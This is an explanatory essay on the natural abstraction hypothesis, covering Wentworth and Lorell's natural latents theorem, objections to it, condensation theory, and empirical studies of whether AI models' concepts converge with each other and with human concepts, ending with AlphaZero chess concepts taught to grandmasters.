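A cubic centimetre of air contains about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ molecules. To predict how that air will affect them, someone across the room needs only a few numbers, such as its temperature and pressure, because collisions between molecules quickly erase the effect of everything else. In slides about the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth argued that something like this must be true fairly often, or science wouldn't work as it does.

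The hypothesis is that the physical world can be summarized well, that human concepts match these summaries, and that other minds will use them too. The first part could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence that minds converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. But babies have the same kind of brain as the adults who teach them, so this is weak evidence about very different minds. Wentworth and Lorell also cite similarities that researchers have measured between AI models. Their theorem addresses when a translation must exist, which is a narrower question than the hypothesis.

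### The theorem and its proof

Alice and Bob each have a model of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Both models give the same probability to every combination of the two. A latent variable Λ may then have two properties:

- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

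A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent. Temperature is approximately one when X₁ and X₂ are well-separated chunks of gas in a box that has reached a steady state. It satisfies redundancy because measuring either chunk gives almost the same temperature. It also satisfies mediation, since once Bob knows the temperature, he can learn almost nothing about the exact motions of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other.

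The central result is that any mediator determines anything redundantly present in the two parts. Suppose Bob knows a mediator M, and R is a quantity he could read off either part. Given M, Bob learns nothing new about X₂ from X₁. But he can read R off X₁, and R is also a fact about X₂, so he must already have known R.

The same argument fits on one line. Redundancy means that R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂, so

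H(R | M) = I(f₁(X₁); f₂(X₂) | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) = 0.

The first step holds because the entropy of R equals the information that R carries about itself. The inequality follows from applying the data-processing inequality again, to each part.

So if Alice's concept is a natural latent, any mediator that Bob uses will determine it. Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse. They assume that both agents' latent variables are mediators, because a good model should explain why the two parts of the world are related. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable, since he can learn nothing more about X₁ from X₂ once he knows X₁ completely. A concept that Alice can always translate must therefore be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so the concept must be a function of X₂ too. Alice's concept is therefore guaranteed to be a function of Bob's latent variables if and only if it is a natural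 latent.

In a toy version of the gas, each half of the box can be in one of four states. States a and b occur only when the gas is hot, and c and d only when it is cold. Hot and cold are equally likely, and for a given temperature, the state of one half is independent of the state of the other.

| Bob's latent variable | Bits | Makes the halves independent? | Determines the temperature? |
|---|---|---|---|
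| Hot or cold | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Exact state of the left half | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Exact state of both halves | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the left half is in state a | 0.81 | No | No |

Temperature is the smallest mediator here, because every other mediator contains it. If Alice's concept were the exact state of the left half, it would still be a mediator, but you couldn't work it out from the right half. If Bob thought only in terms of hot and cold, he couldn't tell whether Alice meant a or b.

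If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so they have the same concept under different labels.

### Two thousand coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare, so Wentworth and Lorell also worked out what happens when the conditions hold only approximately. They imagine someone who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The median is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. As in Alice's model, the coin's bias could be anything from 0 to 1.

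The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority result is approximately redundant, because the two batches usually have the same majority. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

That figure is easy to check roughly. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03. About 6% of possible biases lie within 0.03 of a fair coin, and for those the majority is close to a toss-up, with about 1 bit of uncertainty. For the rest, the majority is nearly certain, so the average should be about 0.06 bits.

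Wentworth and Lorell's general bound is

H(R | M) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

where ε_med measures how far M falls short of mediation and ε_red how far R falls short of redundancy. Here ε_med is 0, so someone who knows the bias can be uncertain about the majority by at most about 0.12 bits. The true figure is about 0.04, so the bound is loose but still useful.

The theorem also applies to Bob and his urn. His model predicts the second batch using only the numbers of red and black balls after the first, so those numbers are a mediator. He can recover Alice's concept of the majority just by checking which colour is more common, even though their models have very different structures.

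The majority isn't a natural latent, though, because it accounts for slightly less than 1 of the nearly 4 bits of information the two batches share. Alice can still translate it, because redundancy alone is enough for translation. Mediation appears in the "if and only if" result because Wentworth and Lorell require it of both agents from the start.

### An agent that abstracts nothing

Since raw data count as a mediator, Bob doesn't need any abstractions for the theorem to apply to him. He could keep track of every molecule, like Dennett's Martians. If temperature is a natural latent, his records still determine the temperature.

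This guarantees only that Bob could compute the temperature. He may never represent it in his model or use it in a decision.

The theorem also doesn't limit how much computation the translation takes. A concept could be a function of an AI system's latent variables even if no one, including the system, can calculate it in practice. Similarly, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them from the product can take too much computation to be feasible.

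### When the assumptions fail

Alice and Bob must make the same predictions about the two parts. Suppose Alice thinks a box of gas is a single open chamber, but Bob knows that an insulating wall divides it into two halves with unrelated temperatures. Because the halves are independent in Bob's model, he needs no latent variable to connect them, and nothing in his model corresponds to Alice's concept of "the temperature of the gas".

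This assumption is a serious restriction for AI systems with far greater capacity, since people would want such systems largely because they predict better. Wentworth and Lorell allow agents to disagree about other parts of the world, so their result is most useful for things people already predict well, and much less useful where a system knows something that people don't. For example, the result doesn't show that the concept of phlogiston could be translated into Lavoisier's theory, because his theory made different predictions.

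The agents must also divide their observations in the same way. Alice might split the box into left and right halves, while Bob might put the positions of all the molecules in one part and their velocities in the other. In an ideal gas at a steady temperature, the positions carry no information about the velocities. Bob therefore can't infer the temperature from the positions, so it is not redundant under his division.

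Bob's latent variables must also explain everything that connects the two parts. If an agent has a narrow purpose, its variables may not do this. In the parcel depot, staff who recorded only urgency had no information about weight. If heavy parcels both compress a spring and slow a conveyor belt, those staff can't explain why the two effects occur together, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. A change of purpose can therefore remove a concept even if it is a natural latent.

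Finally, a natural latent may not exist. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact one exists only if some quantity always has the same value in both parts and the parts are independent once that value is known. Suppose someone draws a coin from the earlier bag of one fair and one loaded coin, and Alice and Bob each see a separate batch of its flips. The coin's identity is an exact mediator, but how well a single batch reveals it depends on the batch's size.

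| Flips in each batch | Remaining uncertainty about the coin, in bits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 100 | Less than 0.0001 |

No exact natural latent exists when each separate part of the world contains only one flip of the coin, but with a hundred flips in each part, the coin's identity is a natural latent for almost every purpose. A concept is therefore easier to translate when each part contains plenty of evidence about it.

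### Would "harm" or "consent" qualify?

Wentworth and Lorell's examples are gases, coins, dice and similar systems, so the idea that words like "harm" and "consent" name natural latents is conjecture.

Suppose a patient agrees to an operation, and the two parts are the signed form and her conversation with the surgeon. If she agreed freely, both will normally show it. But if her relatives pressed her to sign, the form may look exactly the same. Redundancy then fails, because the form alone doesn't show whether she agreed freely, and this is one of the cases where a rule about consent matters most.

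The concept of harm is hard to translate for a different reason. A broken leg shows up both on an X-ray and in the way someone walks, so "broken leg" may well be close to a natural latent. But when a surgeon breaks a badly healed bone to set it properly, whether the break counts as harm depends on what would have happened otherwise, which can't be determined from the X-ray or the limp.

The two parts could instead be two halves of a very large library. Each half would show nearly the same pattern in how people use the word "harm", just as each batch of a hundred flips shows roughly how biased the coin is. An agent that could fully explain what the halves have in common would have enough information to recover the pattern. This is probably the best argument that a capable AI system could work out what people mean by "harm".

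But the argument works only for uses common enough to appear in both halves, which excludes a new kind of harm or one that a few specialists discuss in a single book. Where people disagree about what counts as harm, both halves would contain the disagreement but not a way to settle it.

### Harwood's objection

*Abstractions are not Natural* (Harwood, 2024) argues that minds share abstractions almost entirely because the minds themselves are similar. An agent with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue". Someone who has never encountered a laptop won't form the concept "laptop", and a tarantula won't understand "Bulgaria" no matter how much history it is taught. In Harwood's view, two minds need similar senses, environments, constraints and goals to converge on the same abstractions.

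He illustrated the last two with a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. The player moves a cursor and can flip the square beneath it from one colour to the other. System A earns a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. With unlimited memory, it could store a separate instruction for each of the 72 combinations of position and colour. If it has to be a short program, it can manage with four, because it can treat all the squares in each half alike. Pressure to save memory thus produces the concepts "top half" and "bottom half".

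System B has the same senses, board and memory limit, but it earns points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. Harwood expects it to learn "rim" and "middle" instead. He didn't train either system, so this is a thought experiment, but it is plausible and matches what Yang and colleagues proved about descriptions that serve independent purposes.

Harwood warned that if defenders of the hypothesis exclude all such cases, they will end up close to a "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", on which minds converge if they "are exactly the same in every respect". He suggested that researchers could avoid this by measuring similarity and trying to show that only very large changes in an agent's goals would change its concepts much. Or they could claim only that the world has objective abstractions, and separately prove that agents need those abstractions to achieve their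 goals.

In a comment on Harwood's essay, Wentworth accepted that agents need to share mostly the same environment but rejected the other conditions. People can't see infrared, microwaves or radio waves, yet all of them became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He agreed that it would count against his hypothesis if agents with different goals and constraints failed to converge, but only if their goals rewarded fairly general abilities and the agents actually acquired them.

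On Wentworth's account, each environment has a specific, discrete set of natural abstractions. Weak or specialised agents use some of them, and very capable agents can use nearly all. An agent could do without them, but it might need exponentially more computation or data. He therefore expects almost every highly capable system to use them in practice.

This claim is more definite than the trivial one because it predicts that agents won't choose from a continuous range of possible concepts. But general ability has to be measured without reference to concepts. Otherwise, the claim's defenders could dismiss any agent that failed to converge as not general enough.

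The grid game is also a poor test of the natural latents theorem. Each square starts with a random colour, so no part of the board carries information about any other, and there is nothing for a natural latent to explain. "Top half" matters only because of the scoring. In another reply to Harwood, both systems play on the same board. Their goals require opposite colours on 18 of the 36 squares, so each has a reason to predict what the other will do. System B would learn "top half" to anticipate System A.

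An AI system that works among people has the same kind of reason to learn human concepts, because they help it predict what people do. But System B would use "top half" only to predict its opponent, and would still try to make the rim white. Similarly, an AI system could know what people call "harm" without giving the concept any role in its goals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, takes a position between Harwood's and Wentworth's in a comment that came up in the same discussion. He would not be surprised if an AI system had a recognisable concept of "electron", because electrons are part of the natural world that it has to predict. He expects much larger differences in concepts that involve facts about the system itself. For instance, it might have no concept of something being "easy to understand", because easiness isn't in the environment.

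### Do natural concepts depend on scale?

A further objection is that even temperature, Wentworth's favourite example, depends on the observer's choices. Physicists measure the thermodynamic entropy of a gas by counting the microscopic arrangements that fit a coarse description of it. In classical physics, positions and speeds vary continuously, so physicists must first divide the possibilities into cells, and nothing in the theory fixes the size of the cells. The entropy of an isolated gas also increases only in a coarse description, and not when physicists follow the exact probabilities of every arrangement.

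For a fixed amount of a simple gas, the choice of cell size doesn't affect differences in entropy, because changing it adds the same constant to every entropy value.

Scale matters more for natural latents, because it determines how well each chunk reveals the temperature. An estimate based on the speeds of ten molecules has a typical error of about 26%. For a cubic micrometre of air, which contains about 25 million molecules, the error is below 0.02%. Temperature is therefore close to redundant for chunks of a micrometre or more, but not for chunks of ten molecules. An agent that dealt with only a few molecules at a time would have little use for temperature.

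As the objection shows, a concept is natural only relative to a way of dividing up the world. That doesn't make the choice of division arbitrary, because chunks a micrometre, a millimetre or a metre across all lead to the same concept, temperature. An agent with much finer senses than ours could still group its observations into chunks of these sizes, and would find temperature if it did.

Theories at different scales may also fail to fit together neatly. Ray optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines, predicts infinite brightness along the curve of light that often forms at the bottom of a cup. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness, with fine fringes around the curve. The philosopher Robert Batterman argues from such cases that neither theory explains the pattern without the other. If he is right, a more detailed theory need not be a refinement of the one before it.

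Wentworth and Lorell claim that a scientist's concept will carry over to a later theory, even if the whole of the old theory does not, when three conditions hold. The concept must be a natural latent over two parts of the world, the old theory must have predicted both parts correctly, and the new theory must fully explain how the two parts are connected. These conditions can hold for Newton's theory of gravity in everyday situations, even though Einstein's theory describes space and time in a completely different way.

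Agents may also share concepts because they learned from the same sources. Satellite photographs, medical scans and written records reflect what people chose to measure and the instruments they built to measure it. Two AI systems trained on such data could converge on concepts that suit human-scale measurements, and researchers could infer little from that convergence about a mind with other sources of data.

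### Condensation

Natural latents capture what separate parts of the world have in common, but most bodies of knowledge contain many overlapping pieces. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation describes how an agent should organise them. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains the theory using an information desk where clerks answer questions from a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

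In one of Demski's examples, questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations. Suppose the differential equations take 100 pages and each subject needs 50 more.

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for one subject | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 200 | 200 |
| One notebook per subject, with the equations copied into each | 150 | 300 |
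| Separate notebooks for the equations and each subject | 150 | 200 |

Giving the equations their own notebook is at least as good as either alternative in every case. The clerks never fetch a page they don't need or fetch the same page twice. Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if this is true for every set of questions. The shared notebook plays a role like that of a natural latent, but the theory also covers information that only one question requires.

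Condensation rewards an agent for keeping separate ideas separate, a structure that ordinary compression doesn't produce. Even the shortest possible compressed file can be unintelligible, because the reader usually has to unpack all of it to answer one question.

Eisenstat proved that if two agents both organise the answers to the same questions almost perfectly, the latent variables they use must approximately correspond. *Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) summarises this as the claim that "there is a right answer" to what the concepts in some data are. According to Demski, Eisenstat is more cautious. He finds Wentworth's approach too objective and wants a theory of what agents have in common that doesn't assume a universally correct way to describe the world. Demski comments that the mathematics doesn't reflect this caution, since it gives conditions under which one set of latent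 variables is correct, apart from how the agent labels them.

Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. With only two questions, the shared notebook must meet the same conditions as a natural latent, so perfect condensation is impossible for the bag of coins when each batch contains only one flip. The theory also measures only how much text the clerks fetch, not how much computation they need. Demski finds the rules about tags and simultaneous questions artificial, although the results depend on them.

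*Research directions in condensation* (2026) describes cases where a weaker kind of agreement may be the best available. Suppose two agents summarise a random walk, in which each step goes up or down by chance, by recording its position at certain times. If they choose different times, none of their records match, but each agent can estimate any one of the other's records fairly well from a few of its own. One agent's concept then translates into a combination of several of the other's. The survey also calls for less artificial examples than its main illustration of nearly perfect condensation, which is a set of numbers, each the sum of the rolls of two biased dice.

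Eisenstat's result, like Wentworth and Lorell's, depends on what the agents agree on beforehand. It assumes that they start with the same questions, which Demski suggests reading as whatever the agent wants to know. If one agent wants to know how heavy a parcel is and another wants to know how urgent it is, the theorem gives no reason to expect their concepts to match.

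## Do AI systems' concepts grow more like ours with scale?

Chris Olah, who studies the inside of neural networks, has conjectured that AI systems' concepts become clearer to people as the systems improve, and later become alien. Evan Hubinger (2019) explained the reasoning in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. Very simple models are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity for the concepts they need and rely on rough substitutes. For example, a small image classifier might recognise dogs by brown fur on a green background. A larger model has room for a better concept of a dog, which is also easier for people to recognise. Olah expected this trend to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts would stay sharp but drift away from ours.

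Hubinger warned that the post was his own interpretation, but Olah replied in a comment that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views. The post offers little evidence beyond one example, that InceptionV1, an image classifier more powerful than AlexNet, is also easier to interpret. In a later review, the researcher Daniel Filan objected that nobody knew how these networks constructed their apparent concepts. Researchers can investigate what part of a network detects by searching for the images that activate it most, but Filan pointed out that a wide enough search produces bizarre, unrecognizable images. He added that a system's concepts could be easy to understand but hard to find. Neuroscientists have the same trouble finding ordinary human concepts in the brain's wiring.

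If Olah is right, models' concepts should become more like ours up to about human level, and less like ours beyond it. But much of the evidence comes from comparing models with each other rather than with people.

### Agreement between models

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. The distances between these lists show which inputs the network treats as similar. Researchers can therefore compare two networks by checking whether they treat the same inputs as similar, even if the numbers themselves are completely different.

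*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when trained on different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

To compare networks A and B, Huh and colleagues found the k inputs that each network places nearest to a given input i. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are these two sets of neighbours, the score is

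average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

If each network lists ten neighbours for a photograph of a lighthouse and three appear on both lists, that photograph scores 0.3.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models in this way and tested each on a standard set of visual tasks. Models that could do more of the tasks had more similar representations. They also compared vision models with language models, using captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images.

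The agreement was still low. The highest score was 0.16 out of 1, so the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. With ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs, chance alone would give about 0.01, so the models do have something in common. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or reflects major differences.

The agreement also depended on what a model had learned to do. CLIP, which learns from images together with text, matched language models better than the other vision models did. It lost some of this agreement after further training to sort images into fixed categories. This is consistent with the earlier result that an agent can lose its old concepts when its purpose changes.

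Huh and colleagues gave several reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and a larger model is more likely to find the best of them. They also showed that convergence happens in an idealised world where a model learns to tell whether two observations, a and b, occurred close together in time. The similarity that such a model ideally assigns to them is, apart from a constant,

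log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))].

The similarity between a and b measures how often they occur together relative to chance. If they occur together four times as often as chance predicts, their similarity is 2 bits. A model that learns from images and one that learns from text would arrive at the same similarities.

The proof assumes that each observation corresponds to exactly one event in the world, so that observing loses no information. It therefore does not cover abstractions such as ordinary captions, since "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledged this limit and found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between language and vision models.

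Some of the evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" does involve people. The paper reconstructs one map of colours from how often they appear near each other in photographs, and another from how language models represent colour words. Both roughly match the arrangement of colours that people perceive. The paper also cites a 2021 study by Abdou and colleagues, in which larger language models matched human colour perception more closely. Olah's conjecture predicts this for models below human level, but the evidence covers only colour.

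### Is the convergence an artefact of size?

Some similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when the models have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić traced this to two causes in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026).

One is width, the number of values in each representation. It affects a popular measure called centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in the other. A score of 1 means that the two sets match apart from their overall scale. If both representations are pure noise, spread evenly over d dimensions, Gröger and colleagues' formula implies an expected score of about d/(n + d) for n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, this gives:

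| Width of both representations | Expected CKA from noise alone |
|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 |
| 8,192 | 0.89 |

The table exaggerates the effect for real representations, which are spread less evenly, but it shows why a wide model's representations can appear similar to whatever they are compared with.

The other cause is depth. Each layer of a network has its own representation of the input, and researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 comparisons, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. Even if all the matches were due to chance, the highest of 2,304 scores would usually be higher than the highest of 144.

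To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right images, and repeated the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. This showed what score τ a pair of models would rarely exceed by chance. They then replaced the original score s with

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or with zero if s was below τ. For example, if s is 0.6 and τ is 0.5, the corrected score is 0.2.

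Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. It lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between ability and the overlap of neighbour lists stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models become increasingly alike in which things they represent as close together, but found little evidence that they converge on the same distances or overall arrangement. They called this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

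Two systems with the same sense of which things are similar could still apply a safety rule differently. They could agree that shoving is more like hitting than like shouting, yet draw the boundary of "harm" in different places.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) dispute this correction in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They argue that correcting the best score across all layers can hide real convergence, because the chance level of that score can rise with model size. For one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and CKA into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead, either middle or final, the correction did not change the direction of the trend. They conclude that global convergence "remains open".

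Shi and colleagues also discuss a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues, which found that the overlap between models' nearest neighbours collapses when researchers test the models on many more inputs. Part of the explanation is that ten neighbours are the nearest 1% of 1,000 images but the nearest 0.01% of 100,000, so the models have to agree on much finer distinctions in the larger set. For some types of model, the overlap stayed nearly stable if the number of neighbours grew with the number of inputs. Models may therefore share coarse groupings but differ over the details, as agents would if they refined the same concepts in different ways.

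*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to.

### Human categories in language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people, using psychology experiments from the 1970s in which people judged how well items fitted categories, such as whether a chair is a good example of furniture. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories. The researchers took the representations of these items from more than 40 models with between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

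They first grouped the items by how close together each model placed them, using as many groups as there were human categories. They then compared these groups with the human categories on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groups. All the models did better than chance, scoring about 0.55 at their best layers.

Model size made little difference to the scores. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. BERT learns by filling in missing words, whereas most recent language models learn by predicting the next one. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed representation, scored about as well as modern models.

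Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through its training. Its agreement with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 steps, then improved only gradually over the remaining 457,000.

The models did much worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so a model with a human-like concept might place "robin" closer to "bird". BERT's distances had a correlation of 0.38 with human ratings, but the correlation was below 0.15 for most models that predict the next word. This test measures only distances between representations, so a model might still answer correctly if asked which bird is more typical.

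Finally, Shani and colleagues compared how efficiently people and models group items. They scored each grouping by adding the number of bits a group label gives about an item to the average spread of items within each group. A lower score means a better compromise between simplicity and detail. The models' groups scored lower than the human categories, so Shani and colleagues concluded that models compress more efficiently, while people keep richer distinctions.

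This comparison favours the models because it measures spread by distances in a model's own representations, and the method that formed the models' groups works by reducing that same spread. The result doesn't conflict with Zaslavsky and colleagues' finding that human colour words are nearly optimal, because they measured distance by human perception, and human categories can be efficient by that measure without being efficient by a model's.

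The evidence on vision is also mixed. Huh and colleagues cite a 2018 study showing that models trained for unrelated tasks match people's judgments of which images look similar. But developers can also train models directly to resemble people. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) aims to bring vision models closer to human perception in both fine and broad distinctions. To the extent that such training works, a model's likeness to people depends on its developers' aims as well as its size.

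### Why larger models predict reading times worse

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if human brains also approach the shared model that Huh and colleagues describe, larger language models should match brain data better. Reading times provide a related test of behaviour, because people spend longer on words they don't expect. A language model gives each word a probability p based on the words before it, and the word's surprisal is −log₂ p. A word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10 bits.

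Early studies found that better language models predicted reading times more accurately. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, found that better models predicted them less accurately. They tested 17 models from three families, ranging from 124 million to 66 billion parameters, against reading times from 181 people who read ten stories at their own pace and eye-tracking data from ten people who read 67 newspaper editorials.

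Oh and Schuler first predicted the reading times from simple facts, such as the length of each word, and then measured how much a model's surprisal improved the prediction. In every model family and on both sets of data, each larger model improved it less than the one before.

The larger models especially underestimated how long people spend reading nouns, adjectives and names. Oh and Schuler suggest that these models have learned so much from their training text that they can predict words that surprise an ordinary reader. For example, a model whose training text contains a minor politician's name thousands of times can easily predict the surname from the first name, but most readers can't.

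Their follow-up, *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (2023), varied model size and the amount of training text separately. Most models of current sizes predicted human reading times best after about two billion tokens of training, and less well after that. The decline appeared to come mainly from the amount of training text, which is far more than anyone reads in a lifetime.

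This rise and fall resembles Olah's curve, but the turning point comes too early to support his explanation. The Pythia language models reach it after less than 1% of their 300 billion training tokens, when their predictions closely match simple counts of which words follow each other.

Michaelov and Levy (2026) argue in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* that these simple counts explain the whole pattern. They compared word counts from six large collections of text with the reading times of 470 people. How often a word occurs, and how often it follows the preceding word, correlated with reading times better than counts based on longer sequences. Across ten Pythia models, surprisal generally matched reading times best at the point in training when it most resembled such counts.

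They suggest that readers don't have time for more. People usually spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the brain has to start preparing the next eye movement before that time is up. The brain response associated with activating a word's meaning comes 300 to 500 milliseconds after the word appears, so the eyes must often move before the reader has fully worked out what the sentence means so far.

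A prediction based only on the previous word treats all passages ending in that word the same. If Michaelov and Levy are right, people group passages this coarsely because they have little time, and a model with more capacity doesn't need to. Reading times would then be better evidence of human speed than of human concepts, and a large model could predict them poorly yet still have an ordinary concept of a politician.

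### Where the likeness comes from

Models learn mostly from text and photographs that people chose to produce. A model may form the category "furniture" because the world is easiest to describe that way, or only because writers already group tables with chairs. Shani and colleagues' results show that patterns of word use can be enough to produce humanlike categories. Word2Vec and GloVe learned only from which words people use near each other, yet they reproduced human categories about as well as much larger models.

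The colour maps are somewhat better evidence that the world itself plays a part, because one came from photographs and the other from text. But people chose both the photographs and the words. Huh and colleagues add that many developers are trying to imitate human reasoning, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. If models' concepts resemble ours mainly because of human data and human aims, the resemblance might fade in systems that learn from scientific instruments or by trial and error.

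Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. Two thermal cameras agree about a scene, but neither shows what a person sees. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Xeno-Interpretability* that language models could similarly converge on a distinction that people have no adequate way to describe. Gröger and colleagues' scores measure agreement between vision models and language models, so they can't rule this out.

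Models' representations may be similar because engineers build the models in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained models with random settings had an average CKA of 0.864, compared with only 0.612 for trained models. The paper concludes that learning makes models more different, and that the remaining similarity comes from their shared design and data.

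The numbers don't prove that conclusion. Training could destroy one kind of similarity and create another, so the 0.612 may not be a remnant of the 0.864. But the comparison does show that a high score doesn't establish that two models have learned the same concepts.

### Systems beyond human ability

These measurements provide little evidence about what happens beyond human level, which is the part of Olah's conjecture that matters most here. The language models in the studies of categories and reading times had at most 72 billion parameters and were all weaker than the leading systems of 2026. Shani and colleagues couldn't include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude because their method requires access to a model's internal representations.

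The reading-time studies come closest to testing models that exceed human ability, because models that have read far more than any person may predict some words better than people can. In that narrow task, greater ability made the models less like people. But the change came from better predictions, and the studies didn't test whether the models had different concepts.

Huh and colleagues' argument covers models of any size, but it is about models converging on reality, not on human concepts. It is therefore compatible with Olah's conjecture. If human concepts are only a coarse approximation of what models converge on, models that pass human ability could become more like each other and less like us. A rising similarity score between advanced models would then be no reason to trust rules stated in human terms.

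AlphaGo Zero more clearly exceeds people, though only at Go. Asked where it would fall on his curve, Olah said he could offer only "wild speculation" without examining it. He thought it must have abstractions that human players lack, but hoped people could learn them with effort. He expected the shift to alien concepts to be gradual, with each useful abstraction taking more work to understand than the last. In his review, Filan noted that players had learned a great deal from watching Go programs' moves, but as far as he knew, nobody had yet learned anything new about Go by looking inside a program.

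## Do AI systems use concepts that people lack?

An AI system could have concepts that people lack in any of three senses:

- Nobody had thought of the concept, but people can learn it.
- People can use the concept only through an instrument, as they use a Geiger counter to tell radioactive rocks from ordinary ones.
- People can't grasp the concept at all, however much teaching or equipment they have.

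Experiments provide evidence that AI systems use concepts that people lack but can learn, and patterns that people need instruments to detect. The case that AI systems use concepts people cannot understand still rests mostly on argument.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Researchers have done for chess what Filan found missing in Go. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked inside the chess program AlphaZero for concepts that human players don't use, and taught some of them to four grandmasters. AlphaZero plays better than any person, and it learned by playing against itself, without ever seeing a human game. Even so, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had found many close matches between its representations and human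 chess concepts.

The method in the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) starts with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, disagree about the best move. These positions probably depend on something the program learned late in its training.

AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared the network's activity along the line it chose with its activity along lines it rejected. Let z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ be the lists of numbers that represent the two lines at step t. The researchers looked for a list of weights v such that

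v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step.

The dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding the results. If the inequality holds, the chosen line has at least as much of whatever v measures as the rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The researchers favoured simple solutions, in which most weights are zero.

This produced many candidates, but some were already familiar to people and others applied to only one position. Two filters removed most of them.

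The first filter tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped it much less. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

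The other filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and recorded how the network represented each one. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the representations of AlphaZero's games than from those of the human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. The test is indirect, because human players may understand an idea that rarely appears in their games.

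The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and part of its calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
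| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

These percentages correspond to 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, so the fourth player's gain comes from a single puzzle. Together, the four players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52.

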